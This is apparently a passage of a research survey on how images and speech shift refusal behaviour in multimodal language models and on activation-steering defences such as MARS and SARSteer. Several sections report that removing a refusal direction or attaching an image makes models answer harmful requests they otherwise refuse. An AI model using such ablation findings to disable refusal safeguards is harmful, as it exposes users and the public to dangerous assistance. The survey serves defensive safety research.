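*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) gave an early account of such a displacement. It argued that adding an image moves a model's activations out of the range in which its text safety training took place. Yin and colleagues measured the movement in five models, at an early, a middle and a late layer of each. For every request they computed

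Δh = h(request with image) − h(request alone)

The written request is the same in both terms, so Δh isolates the effect of the image. Averaging Δh over many requests gives the direction of the modality shift.

In all 15 combinations of model and layer, every request tested moved at least slightly along the average direction. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average shifts for harmless images and for images from attack test sets had a cosine similarity of 0.949. The lowest similarity in any combination was 0.75. So the direction mostly reflects the presence of an image rather than what it shows.

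The shift still varied between requests. In the same layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the cosine similarity between a request's shift and the average direction was typically 0.68, so the common direction accounted for a little under half of a typical shift's squared length (0.68² ≈ 0.46). The rest was specific to the request or its image, so subtracting the same vector from every request can't correct it.

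To test whether the common part affects refusal, Yin and colleagues subtracted it. They replaced each activation with

h′ = h − ‖Δh‖ û

where û is the average direction at length one and ‖Δh‖ is the length of that request's own shift. In the two-number model from earlier, which refuses when the second number is above 3, suppose an image moves a request from (4, 5) to (5, 1). The shift is (1, −4), with a length of about 4.1. If the average direction is (0, −1), the subtraction gives (5, 5.1). The model refuses again, although the activation has not returned to exactly where it was.

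At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the results for 63 requests from attack test sets were as follows.

| Condition | Refusal rate | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No image | 1.000 | 63 |
| With image | 0.159 | 10 |
| With image, shift subtracted | 0.619 | 39 |
| With image, random direction of equal size subtracted | 0.159 | 10 |

The refusal rate without an image is 1.000 by design, because the researchers kept only requests that the model refused in text. This selection slightly exaggerates the drop, since the model's response to some borderline requests would change under almost any disturbance, but it can't explain the difference between the last two rows. Subtracting the shift restored 29 of the 53 lost refusals, while an equally large random change restored none overall. Subtracting the shift worked better than the random change in 13 of the 15 combinations, or in 11 after a correction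 for multiple tests. The gains were largest at the late layers.

The subtraction didn't stop the model from using the image. On a general test in English, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 68.9% of questions correctly with images and 33.2% without them, and it still scored 68.4% after the subtraction. This fits the idea that the shift mostly marks the presence of an image. However, Yin and colleagues also tested a defence that subtracts a text refusal direction, and its accuracy is exactly the same in all 15 combinations, on both this test and another. Two different directions are unlikely to produce identical scores, so one set of figures may contain an error.

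### How much refusal the shift explains

The size of the effect depends heavily on how refusals are counted. For their main measure, Yin and colleagues checked for refusing phrases at the very start of an answer. When they had a language model judge the answers instead, the average gain from subtracting the shift fell from 0.41 to 0.08. By that measure, the refusal rate with the image present was already 0.81–0.95 before subtraction, which left little room for improvement.

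Yin and colleagues explain that the judge counts soft refusals and deflections that the phrase list misses. If the judge's labels are correct, the images had broken far fewer refusals than the phrase list indicated, and the fall from 1.000 to 0.159 is mostly a change in how the model begins its answers. The two measures gave the same label to only 43% of answers, so at least one of them is unreliable. The effect goes the same way under both measures, since the shift still beat the random direction in 13 combinations under the judge.

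The figure of 0.619 is also unstable. A second evaluation at the same layer, with a different mix of requests, gave 0.349, and a third on 40 requests gave 0.325. In the third, the researchers varied how much of the shift they subtracted. The refusal rate rose from 0.325 at one times the shift to 0.575 at 1.5 times and 0.725 at twice, although they describe the results as levelling off between 1 and 1.5 times. If the subtraction only undid the effect of the image, subtracting about one times the shift should work best. The continued rise suggests that the subtraction also steers the model towards refusal in general.

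The shift overlaps only modestly with the text refusal direction (average cosine similarity 0.35), which is a plausible reason for this. Yin and colleagues interpret both as running from refusal towards compliance, the reverse of the refusal direction as defined earlier, so subtracting either should encourage refusal. The overlap is far above chance, but the text direction accounts for only about 12% of the shift's squared length, so most of the change an image makes to the activations is unrelated to that direction.

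The shift didn't transfer between the two models whose dimensions allowed a test, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B. The directions of their shifts were almost at right angles, with cosine similarities of 0.04 or less. At the middle layer, Pixtral-12B refused 75% of requests after the researchers subtracted its own shift, 10% after they subtracted LLaVA's, and 15% with no subtraction. Each percentage comes from only 20 requests.

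### An image can make a model stricter

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) show in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* that an image can strengthen refusal as well as weaken it. They attached a plain white image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky. They tested 17 open models, some with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings.

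Testing both kinds of request makes it possible to distinguish two changes. A model might become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might tell them apart equally well but require more or less evidence of harm before refusing. Zhang and colleagues separated the two with signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology. If H is the share of harmful requests refused and F is the share of harmless requests refused, then

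separation = z(H) − z(F)
threshold = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. One version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, known as Clean, refused 61.8% of the harmful requests and 20.9% of the harmless ones in text. These become 0.30 and −0.81, giving a separation of 1.11 and a threshold of about 0.25. With the blank image it refused 29.3% and 4.8%, which become −0.55 and −1.67. The separation is now 1.12 and the threshold 1.11. The model told the requests apart as well as before, but it had become much less willing to refuse anything.

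The table gives results for some of the settings. A positive shift means that the model refused more with the blank image.

| Setting | Shift towards refusal | Harmful refused, text → image | Harmless refused, text → image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.73 | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.69 | 76.9% → 92.5% | 4.5% → 15.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Mixed | +0.48 | 87.2% → 95.4% | 56.8% → 71.9% |
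| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning on | +0.03 (unclear) | 92.7% → 91.6% | 40.9% → 45.3% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning off | −0.85 | 93.9% → 69.6% | 43.6% → 20.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Clean | −0.85 | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% |

The threshold moved clearly in 17 of the 22 settings, towards more refusal in 10 and less in 7. Ordinary photographs had nearly the same effect as the blank image, with a correlation of 0.97 across the settings. Neutral text of the same length did not reproduce the effect in 11 of the 15 settings that allowed a comparison. So in most models the shift comes from the presence of an image, not the longer input. The researchers didn't check whether the newly answered harmful requests received useful answers, so the drop in refusal is an upper limit on the added danger.

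These results conflict with Li and colleagues' conclusion that refusal depends mainly on the written request and not on the image. Zhang and colleagues call that conclusion incorrect, but much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of requests. Li and colleagues selected intents that models almost always refuse in text, which leaves little room for an image to increase refusal. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the two studies' results on harmful requests were nearly identical. A blank image raised refusal from 97.0% to 98.5% in one and from 96.9% to 98.5% in the other. On the harmless requests that only Zhang and colleagues used, the same image raised refusal from 50.3% to 77.6%. Li and colleagues' conclusion holds fairly well for clear-cut requests in most of the models they tested, but not for borderline requests or for models such as MiMo-VL-7B, which they didn't test.

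Zhang and colleagues also found that refusal can change while the model's representation of the request stays the same. In these models, each token receives information only from tokens before it, so when the image comes after the request, the activations at the request's tokens are identical with and without the image. Refusal still changed clearly in 14 of the 19 settings with this order. The image must affect refusal later, when the model processes the image or prepares its answer. When the researchers prevented later tokens from attending to the image in MiMo-VL-7B, refusal of harmful requests rose from 67.9% to 96.0%, slightly above its level in text.

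Xu and colleagues' diagnosis doesn't cover this case, because it concerns harmful pictures that the refusal layers fail to detect. Here the harmful words are in the text, and the model has processed them exactly as it would without the image. A developer could bring every picture's activations close to its caption's, and the model's refusal threshold could still shift whenever a user attaches a photograph.

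The modality shift also seems to contribute to stricter refusal. Zhang and colleagues applied Yin and colleagues' intervention to Qwen3-VL-8B at the last token before the answer, using 100 harmless requests. The blank image increased refusals from 44 to 81. Adding the average shift to requests without an image increased refusals from 44 to 65, and subtracting it from requests with an image reduced them from 81 to 64. Random directions of the same size had no clear effect. Subtracting the shift therefore makes refusal less likely in this model, the opposite of its effect in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so anyone who uses the subtraction as a repair has to check its effect in each model.

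No one has yet explained why an image makes some models stricter and others looser. The two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B have the same architecture, but an image made one stricter and the other looser, which suggests that training matters more than architecture. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a white image increased refusals after safety training on images. Such training may teach a model to treat any image as a reason for caution.

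## Applying a refusal direction learned from text to images and video

An image can make a model refuse more or less often regardless of what it shows, so steering refusal requires separating evidence of harm from the presence of an image. D'Incà and colleagues tried to do this without using any harmful images. Their method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), takes a refusal direction from written requests and adds it to the model's activations while it processes an image or video. They first tried the text direction unchanged, then corrected the problems they found.

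### Steering with the uncorrected direction

The researchers started with 100 malicious instructions and 100 harmless ones. They kept only the malicious requests that each model refused and the harmless ones that it answered. They then computed a refusal direction for every layer from the activations at the last token of the input. The models then captioned safe and unsafe pictures from a dataset called ViSU, while the researchers replaced the activation at one layer with

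h′ = h + α (h · u) u

where u is the refusal direction at length one and α sets the strength. The push is proportional to the activation's own projection, so it amplifies whatever lean towards refusal is already there.

Steering made Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B and InternVL3.5-8B refuse unsafe pictures more often than safe ones at the vast majority of layers. The direction was computed from text alone, so some of the signal does carry over to pictures. But the models also refused many safe pictures. Steering Gemma 3 at layer 10 made it refuse 96.4% of them. Raising α increased refusals of both safe and unsafe pictures in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, but in Gemma 3 refusals of unsafe pictures had already started to fall at α = 2.

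D'Incà and colleagues traced the problem to the projection. Safe and unsafe pictures both projected strongly onto u, and the average difference between their projections was small in all three models and close to zero in Gemma 3. The formula therefore applied a large shift to every picture.

A projection can be large even when the model isn't about to refuse. Without steering, these models refused at most 0.5% of the safe pictures. In the earlier two-number example, even the answered text requests had a projection of 2 onto u, because a projection depends on where zero lies. This may also explain an apparent conflict with *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025), which found that adding an image to a harmful request moves the activation towards the safe side. That paper measured movement away from text, whereas D'Incà and colleagues measured position relative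 to zero.

### Subtracting the average coloured image

To estimate what all images contribute, the researchers ran randomly coloured images through each model. These images have no meaning, so subtracting their average activation m should leave evidence of harm intact:

h_c = h − m

After this re-centring, the gap between safe and unsafe pictures widened across layers and models. The re-centring needs very few images. Using 8 coloured images instead of 128 changed the refusal rate for unsafe pictures by less than one percentage point in four of the five models tested, and by about four points in Molmo2-8B.

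MARS then steers only if the remaining projection is positive:

s = max(0, h_c · u) u

It sets the size of the step from the text data. If a and b are the centred averages for answered and refused text, then

r = the smaller of ‖h_c − a‖ and ‖h_c − b‖
h′ = h + (r / ‖s‖) s

and h stays unchanged when s is zero. The researchers call the sphere of radius r around h_c a trust region. They argue that a step within it keeps the activation in territory that the text examples cover.

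In the two-number example, the refused text average was (5, 5), the answered one was (2, 1), and u was (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting their midpoint, (3.5, 3), from each average gives (1.5, 2) and (−1.5, −2). Suppose the coloured images average (8, 7).

| Picture | Activation | Projection | After subtraction | New projection | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robber with a knife | (9.5, 7) | 11.3 | (1.5, 0) | 0.9 | 2 |
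| Puppy asleep | (7, 5) | 8.2 | (−1, −2) | −2.2 | none |
| Chef slicing onions | (9.5, 6) | 10.5 | (1.5, −1) | 0.1 | 3 |

With α = 1, the uncorrected formula would give steps of 11.3, 8.2 and 10.5, pushing even the puppy strongly towards refusal. After the subtraction, the puppy's projection is negative, so MARS leaves it unchanged. The robber gets a step of 2, which raises the projection from 0.9 to 2.9, above the refused average of 2.5.

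The chef example shows a weakness in the method, because its projection is barely positive but its step is longer than the robber's. Dividing by ‖s‖ cancels the size of the projection, so the projection determines only whether to steer, and the distance from the text averages determines how far. A harmless picture with a barely positive projection therefore gets a full step, and the step is longer if the picture differs from the text examples for reasons unrelated to harm. MARS also always moves to the edge of its trust region.

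### Choosing the layer from text

MARS steers at a single layer, which it selects using another 100 harmful and 100 harmless written requests. It scores each layer on how closely its refusal direction matches one computed from the new requests, how accurately the two text averages sort those requests, and how far the harmless ones fall on the answered side. It then rescales the three scores, adds them up and picks the layer with the highest total. The selected layer was between 22 and 26 in the five models.

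The result can depend heavily on this rule. When D'Incà and colleagues left out the sorting score, the rule picked a different layer in Molmo2, and the share of unsafe pictures the model refused fell from 68.1% to 12.3%. In InternVL3.5, leaving out the score for matching directions also changed the layer, and refusals rose from 70.4% to 96.3% for unsafe pictures and from 10.3% to 21.5% for safe ones. The two Qwen models were more stable, since any two of the scores selected the same layer.

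A rule based partly on how well a layer separates harmful from harmless requests can also fail because steering at a layer with clear separation may have little effect. *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that steering at layers 18–20 for visual tokens barely changed refusal, although the direction clearly separated safe from unsafe inputs there. At layers 7–10, a step of 1 raised the refusal rate from 84% to 94%, but a step of 4 cut it to 6%. The step size therefore needs a limit, even if the one in MARS is imperfect.

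### Results on images and video

The table gives percentages before and after MARS. MMMU is a general test of reasoning about images. The column without re-centring shows results with only that step removed from the method.

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | Safe images refused, no re-centring | Unsafe videos refused | MMMU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2 → 43.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | 4.0 | not tested | 39.8 → 39.8 |
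| Molmo2-8B | 0.2 → 68.1 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 99.2 | 28.8 → 69.2 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 11.2 → 70.4 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 63.9 | 4.7 → 11.9 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.2 → 78.5 | 0.1 → 2.2 | 14.8 | 28.8 → 88.2 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 5.3 | 26.2 → 78.2 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

Every model refused substantially more of the unsafe pictures, but refusals of safe ones also rose, by between 0.5 and about 10 percentage points. Re-centring was essential for Molmo2, because without it the model refused 99.2% of safe pictures and 97.1% of unsafe ones.

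Steering could help the models tell harmful pictures from harmless ones, or only make them more likely to refuse. The separation measure from signal detection theory, which Zhang and colleagues used for blank images, can roughly distinguish the two when applied to these figures. With steering, separation rises from about 0.2 to 1.9 in Molmo2 and from 2.0 to 2.8 in Qwen3-VL, but stays at about 2.1 or 2.2 in Gemma 3. So in Gemma 3, MARS mostly lowered the threshold for refusing. The values before steering are imprecise because the models then refused so few safe pictures. Re-centring didn't improve separation in every model. Without it, Qwen3-VL refused 97.9% of unsafe pictures and 14.8% of safe ones, a separation of about 3.1, compared with 2.8 with it.

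The sign of the projection separates most harmful pictures from harmless ones. When the researchers removed the rule that MARS steers only on positive projections, refusal rates hardly changed. Without the rule, MARS pushed pictures with negative projections away from refusal, which lowered MMMU-Pro scores by a point or two in most of the models. MARS therefore uses the text direction both to classify a picture as harmful or harmless and to produce a refusal. The experiments don't show how much producing a refusal depends on this particular direction, because they don't compare it with a random direction of the same length. Yin and colleagues' random directions generally failed to restore refusals, so a random push probably wouldn't explain the MARS results, but the comparison would be easy to run.

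The results are good evidence for two of the three strengths of carrying over, reading and control across modalities. They are evidence against the third, unaided refusal, because the same models refused only 0.2–22.9% of unsafe pictures without steering. However, the models only had to describe the pictures, as in Xu and colleagues' tests.

D'Incà and colleagues also tested requests for instructions, using harmful pictures from the HADES set that contain written cues. The models refused 77–97% of the time when the accompanying text stated the harmful request, but only 17–65% of the time when it neutrally asked them to explain how to perform the activity in the picture. MARS raised refusal of the neutral requests to 59% in Gemma 3 and to at least 88% in the other four models, where it exceeded the rate for the explicitly harmful text. Li and colleagues found that refusal carries over more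 easily when a picture contains words, so this is an easier test than ViSU.

MARS helped even a model with weak text safety. LLaVA-1.5-13B refused only 33 of the 100 malicious instructions, so the researchers computed its refusal direction from those 33. MARS raised its refusal rates from almost zero by 28 points on ViSU and 32 points on HADES, though they remained low.

### Where the method fails

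Refusal of unsafe videos rose by at least 40 percentage points in three models but by only 7 in InternVL3.5. The researchers estimated the modality shift from coloured images, and the shift for video may be different in InternVL3.5, though the same estimate worked in the other models. InternVL3.5 can be made to refuse unsafe videos, since another defence called SASA, which trains a safety classifier on multimodal data, raised its refusal rate to 76.9%.

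The video benchmark also pairs unsafe videos with harmless-sounding requests, and the researchers report no results for safe videos, so we can't tell whether the models became more selective or just refused more videos. In one encouraging example, the unsteered Molmo2 gave instructions for copying what a video showed someone doing to a cat in a pool. After steering, it declined and explained that the video showed someone forcibly holding the cat in the water. Indiscriminate steering is unlikely to produce a refusal that correctly describes the harm, but this is a single example that the researchers chose.

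With steering, Qwen3.5 lost about a quarter of its MMMU score, even though it refused only 0.6% of the safe ViSU pictures. D'Incà and colleagues attribute the loss to modest over-refusal. If they are right, exam questions with diagrams and charts trigger steering far more often than ordinary photographs do, and a low refusal rate on harmless photographs is weak evidence that over-refusal will be low in other uses. Steering may also have made some answers wrong without causing a refusal.

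### What counts as a refusal

The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of a list of set phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". For HADES, they also had a safety classifier, Llama Guard, judge the answers. MARS raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate there from 62.0% to 98.3%, but raised the share of answers judged safe only from 92.0% to 99.6%. Many of the unsteered answers were evidently safe without using any of the phrases.

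Some answers also contained a refusal phrase but weren't classified as safe. After steering, 88.3% of InternVL3.5's answers contained a refusal phrase and only 79.8% were classified as safe, so this happened in at least 8.5% of them. The classifier takes only text, so the researchers gave it HADES's original harmful request in place of the picture. They report only refusal-phrase counts for ViSU and the videos. Yin and colleagues' gains shrank sharply when a language model judged the answers, so the changes in the table may overstate the gain in safety.

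Models can also use refusal phrases for reasons unrelated to harm. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) asked models harmless questions that the accompanying pictures couldn't answer. InternVL3-8B declined 26.6% of them without being told to, and a reply such as "I cannot tell from this image" would match the phrase list. Further training to decline such questions raised refusal, but the trained models sometimes used refusal wording and still tried to answer. In text models, Joad and colleagues found that the style of a refusal varies with the direction used for steering. Two methods could therefore prevent the same amount of harm but score differently on a fixed list of phrases.

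### Other ways to limit over-refusal

Most rival methods are also designed to make a model refuse harmful images without refusing harmless ones, but they use text differently. AdaSteer, which D'Incà and colleagues tested for comparison, derives its steering from text alone and doesn't correct for the modality shift. It raised refusal of unsafe ViSU pictures by at most 4.4 points in any of the five models. On Qwen3.5, though, it raised video refusal to 67.8% without reducing the MMMU score. With SASA, which trains on multimodal data, Gemma 3 refused 90.0% of unsafe pictures but also 71.1% of safe ones, so such training doesn't by itself prevent over-refusal.

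*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) protects harmless inputs more directly. Its method, NullSteer, finds the subspace in which activations for harmless inputs vary and learns a steering update that responds only to the part of an activation outside it. An input that lies entirely within the subspace is not steered. The chef in the earlier example would be left alone if similar kitchen scenes had helped define the subspace. This guarantee depends on how well the sample covers harmless inputs, because an unusual but innocent picture may lie partly outside the subspace.

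*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) strengthens the evidence of harm in an image instead of strengthening refusal directly. It takes the language model's vectors for unsafe keywords, finds the image tokens that most resemble them, and adds a weighted sum of the keyword vectors to those tokens before the backbone processes them. It then relies on the backbone's own safety mechanism to refuse. This is closer to Xu and colleagues' diagnosis than MARS is, because it assumes that the mechanism works but receives too weak a signal from images. The method still depends partly on multimodal safety datasets, because some of the keywords come from them.

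Other researchers give images a larger role in learning the direction. *Steering to Say No* (2026) reports that vision contributes only weakly to refusal in its trained steering method, and adds a training term based on how activations change when only the image differs. *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs* builds a dictionary of 15,000 concept directions from more than 400,000 captions and images. D'Incà and colleagues' video results for InternVL3.5 suggest that text directions don't work equally well everywhere, so such data may still help.

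### Text-derived steering of other concepts

Text directions can also control behaviour other than refusal in a multimodal model. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took vectors from the text-only backbone before its developers added vision. For counting, they averaged the activations at number-related words and subtracted the average for other words in the same sentences. Adding the vectors to the finished vision-language model improved its answers about pictures. The spatial-relations vector raised PaliGemma2-3B's accuracy on questions about object positions from 76.0% to 83.3%. On a separate set of computer-drawn scenes, the counting vector raised Idefics3-8B's accuracy from 59.8% to 94.0%.

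So vision training left the text directions usable, which MARS requires. Two details limit the comparison with MARS. First, Gan and colleagues chose the layer and strength using several hundred image questions, whereas MARS uses only text and coloured images. Second, PaliGemma2-3B improved most when they steered only the tokens of the written question (steering only the image tokens gave 78.7%), so much of the gain may have come from changing how the model handled the question.

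In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for six emotions from stories and, separately, from pictures. They added these vectors only to the image tokens while three models processed photographs of faces. In Qwen3-VL, a vector derived from pictures raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96, making that emotion about 140 times as likely. Vectors derived from stories had similar effects, while random directions had almost none.

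The story and picture vectors for an emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15–0.31, which is well above chance for vectors with thousands of dimensions but far from a match. A modest similarity between the text refusal direction and one computed from images therefore wouldn't rule out the text direction controlling refusal on images. Xing and colleagues also found that adding the anger or fear vector made Qwen3-VL more likely to call a scene dangerous, while adding the happiness vector made it more likely to call the scene safe. This is closer to safety behaviour than counting is, although the model was judging a scene rather than deciding whether to help.

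Steering vectors also transfer between text and images in models that generate both. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied three models that use the same weights for text and image generation. They compared each transferred vector with one computed from the modality being steered. In UniAR, text vectors had 84% of the effect of image vectors on generated images, and image vectors had 74% of the effect of text vectors on generated text. In the other two models, text vectors steered images better than image vectors did, probably because the image vectors were weak.

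The exception was left versus right, which hardly transferred in any model and was difficult to steer even within one modality. Gan and colleagues did have success with spatial relations, but their vector represented spatial language in general, while Zeng and colleagues' vector had to distinguish left from right. Making a model attend to where things are is easier than making it tell left from right. Similarly, making a model respond to weapons may be easier than making it distinguish an attacker holding a knife from a cook holding one.

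## Whether refusal learned from text governs spoken requests

Refusal learned from text should carry over more easily to speech than to pictures, because a recording contains the same words as the written request. Foo and Lee tested whether refusal of spoken requests depends on the audio components or on the backbone by removing directions at different points in several speech models and measuring how much the tendency to refuse fell.

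### Removing a direction at the adapter and in the backbone

A text-to-speech system read aloud 588 harmful requests in 14 categories, taken from standard text benchmarks. Each was paired with a harmless request on the same subject, read in the same synthetic voice. For example, a request to write malware was paired with one about how incident responders contain malware.

Chat models usually begin a refusal with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and a helpful answer with "Sure" or "Here". Foo and Lee fixed a list of openers of each kind in advance and measured

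G = log [ P(refusing opener) / P(complying opener) ]

If a refusing opener has probability 0.90 and a complying one 0.01, this margin is log 90 ≈ 4.5. Harmful clips averaged 6.85 in Qwen2.5-Omni, the study's main model. At that margin, a refusing opener is roughly 940 times as likely as a complying one.

A direction can fit quirks of the requests used to compute it, so they computed directions from ten categories and tested them on the other four: drugs, cyber attacks, biological and chemical harm, and fraud. In a second version, they held out one category at a time. The table shows how much the margin on held-out harmful clips changed when they removed the direction at a single point in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Omni.

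| Where they removed the direction | Four categories held out | One category held out at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | −0.013 | −0.005 |
| Adapter, 16 directions together | −0.14 | not tested |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 | −3.29 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 | −7.53 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 | not tested |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 | −4.96 |

Removing the refusal direction at layer 16 lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25, which slightly favours a complying opener. Removing random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02 at every point. Restoring only each clip's original position along the refusal direction recovered 95% of the lost margin. Adding the direction to harmless clips raised their margin by 7.24.

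Although the result at the adapter was near zero, a check on 16 clips suggests that the model does use the sound, because setting the audio encoder's whole output to zero lowered the margin by 4.7. Foo and Lee computed the adapter's direction from vectors averaged over each clip, which loses most of the information about word order. The test is therefore evidence against a simple harm signal at the adapter, but the adapter could still represent harm in a more complicated way.

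### From text to speech and back

The researchers then passed the same requests to the backbone as text and computed a second direction at layer 16. When the model processed speech, removing this text direction had 0.99 times the effect of removing the audio direction. On text, removing the audio direction had only 0.73 times the effect of removing the text direction. The two directions are about 40 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.76. They can still have nearly the same effect on speech if the part in which they differ has little influence on the first word of the answer.

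This is good evidence that refusal of speech and refusal of text depend on much the same thing inside Qwen2.5-Omni. It is harder to say whether the refusal of speech came from text, because the language model is no longer a text-only one. *ALAS* (Mousavi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developers trained it together with the audio encoder, and some of the shared direction could have come from that training.

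DeSTA2.5, which Foo and Lee also tested, is a cleaner case because its developers kept the language model frozen while adding audio. It refused 87% of the harmful clips, and it can't have learned to do so from sound. But its language model also receives a transcript from a speech recogniser, so part of the input it refuses is text.

Foo and Lee reworded some requests so that they shared few words with the originals, which partly addresses the earlier worry that Qwen2.5-Omni works from an internal transcript. A direction computed from other requests still had 75% of its usual effect on 47 reworded clips, so shared wording can't account for all the transfer. But the reworded requests were also text read aloud, so a model with an internal transcript could have handled them the same way.

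### How much of the effect concerns harm

The harmful requests were ordinary instructions, but the researchers generated the harmless ones from templates, so the direction partly reflects this difference in phrasing. When they recomputed it with naturally worded harmless prompts from the XSTest test set, removing it at layer 16 lowered the margin by 1.79 instead of 7.10. This still reduced the odds of a refusing opener by a factor of about 6, compared with about 1,200 for the original direction.

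Some of this drop is unsurprising. XSTest tests for exaggerated caution, so its harmless prompts sound dangerous, and a model may already lean towards refusing them. Subtracting their average would then remove part of the refusal signal along with the effect of phrasing.

Removing directions that separated one group of harmless clips from another changed the margin by 0.47 on average, but by 1.89 in the largest of eight cases, slightly more than the 1.79 from the natural prompts. Foo and Lee therefore describe their direction as linked to refusal, not as a pure measure of harm. With the natural prompts, removal still had a far larger effect at layer 16 than at layer 8 (1.79 against 0.03), so the conclusion about the effect's location is better supported than the one about its size. Harm was almost perfectly readable at layer 8, as noted earlier, so a probe alone would have been a poor guide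 to where removing the direction would matter.

Four other models, with backbones from three families, also showed large effects in the backbone and small ones at the adapter. The models' written responses did not follow the same pattern.

| Model | Harmful clips refused at first | Margin at first | Change after removal | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
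| Voxtral | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 began with higher margins. Adding each model's change to its starting margin gives about 5.4 for Ultravox and 2.2 for DeSTA2.5, which suggests that both still leaned towards refusal afterwards. That may explain why so few of their answers turned harmful. The sums are rough because the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs. Audio Flamingo 3's change isn't comparable with the others because the researchers computed and tested its direction on the same 41 prompts.

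The first word is also an imperfect guide to the rest of the answer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of the margin matched a judgement of the full answer for 81% of 180 outputs, and for 97% of those with a margin above 3 or below −3. It matched for only 70% of the outputs produced after ablation, where margins were close to zero.

Foo and Lee left out a sixth model, LLaMA-Omni, because it refused almost nothing. That was sensible, since they could only study what refusal depends on in models that refuse. But the study therefore covers speech models in which some refusal had already carried over or been taught, and provides little evidence of how often that happens.

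### A defence that seems to disagree

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) concluded in *SARSteer* that directions computed from text can steer a model towards refusal but those computed from speech can't, which seems to conflict with Foo and Lee's conclusion. They tested this on spoken questions accompanied by a written instruction to give detailed steps. Without any defence, Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 51.6% of the harmful questions. Adding a direction computed from harmful and harmless speech raised this to 84.0%.

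The sign of that direction explains much of the conflict. Lin and colleagues subtracted the harmful average from the harmless one and added the result, which moves a harmful question towards the harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction points the opposite way. Making a harmful request's representation more like a harmless one's should reduce refusal, and it did. Foo and Lee added a speech-derived direction with the opposite sign to Lin and colleagues' and moved the model towards refusal, at least in the first word of its response.

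Lin and colleagues also computed a direction from harmful spoken questions alone, subtracting the average for those the model answered from the average for those it refused. This should have encouraged refusal, but harmful answers rose to 90.8%. They attribute this to harmful and harmless speech staying too far apart at every layer for a direction between them to be useful, but they infer this separation from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances badly.

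Their own method takes its direction from a written refusal. They append the sentence "I cannot assist with that" to each harmful spoken question and measure the average change in activations, v. To protect harmless requests, they then remove the part of v that lies along the ten main directions in which harmless speech varies:

v′ = v − U Uᵀ v

where the columns of U are those ten directions. Adding v′ cut harmful answers from 51.6% to 10.8% in Qwen2-Audio and from 15.6% to 10.0% in another model, Kimi-Audio.

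It also made the models more selective about what they refused. Lin and colleagues tested pairs of similarly worded harmful and harmless questions, such as how to make a fake bank statement and how to obtain an official one. They averaged the share of harmful questions refused and the share of harmless ones not refused. This average rose from 70.2% to 80.0% in Qwen2-Audio and from 61.4% to 88.8% in Kimi-Audio. A written warning in the prompt made Qwen2-Audio refuse 90% of the harmful questions but also 63.6% of the harmless ones, so its average fell to 63.2%.

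A direction derived from text can control how a model answers speech, as D'Incà and colleagues found for images. But this direction represents the effect of a written refusal, not of harmful text. The result shows that the backbone's refusal can be switched on while the model processes speech. It doesn't show whether a harmful spoken request switches it on by itself.

### Where speech and text come together inside the model

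If a model works from an internal transcript, its activation while it processes a spoken word might resemble its activation for the same word in writing. Mousavi and colleagues measured this by running four models on recordings and, separately, on transcripts of them. For each short slice of audio, they compared its activation with those of all T tokens in the transcript and converted the similarities into probabilities. The score is

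score = −log P(correct token) / log T

averaged over slices. With 20 tokens, equal probabilities give log 20 / log 20 = 1, and a probability of 0.2 on the correct token gives 1.61 / 3.00 ≈ 0.54. Lower is better.

The best layers scored between 0.90 and 1.14, so the match between sounds and particular words was weak. Scores just above 1 don't necessarily mean there was no match. The researchers standardise the similarities before converting them, so unrelated audio and text would typically score about 1.13 for a 50-token transcript, if the similarities roughly follow a bell curve. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 1.04 on questions about recorded books and 0.90 on a test of audio understanding. Mousavi and colleagues confirmed a match with the specific words in three of the four models by substituting the transcript of a different recording.

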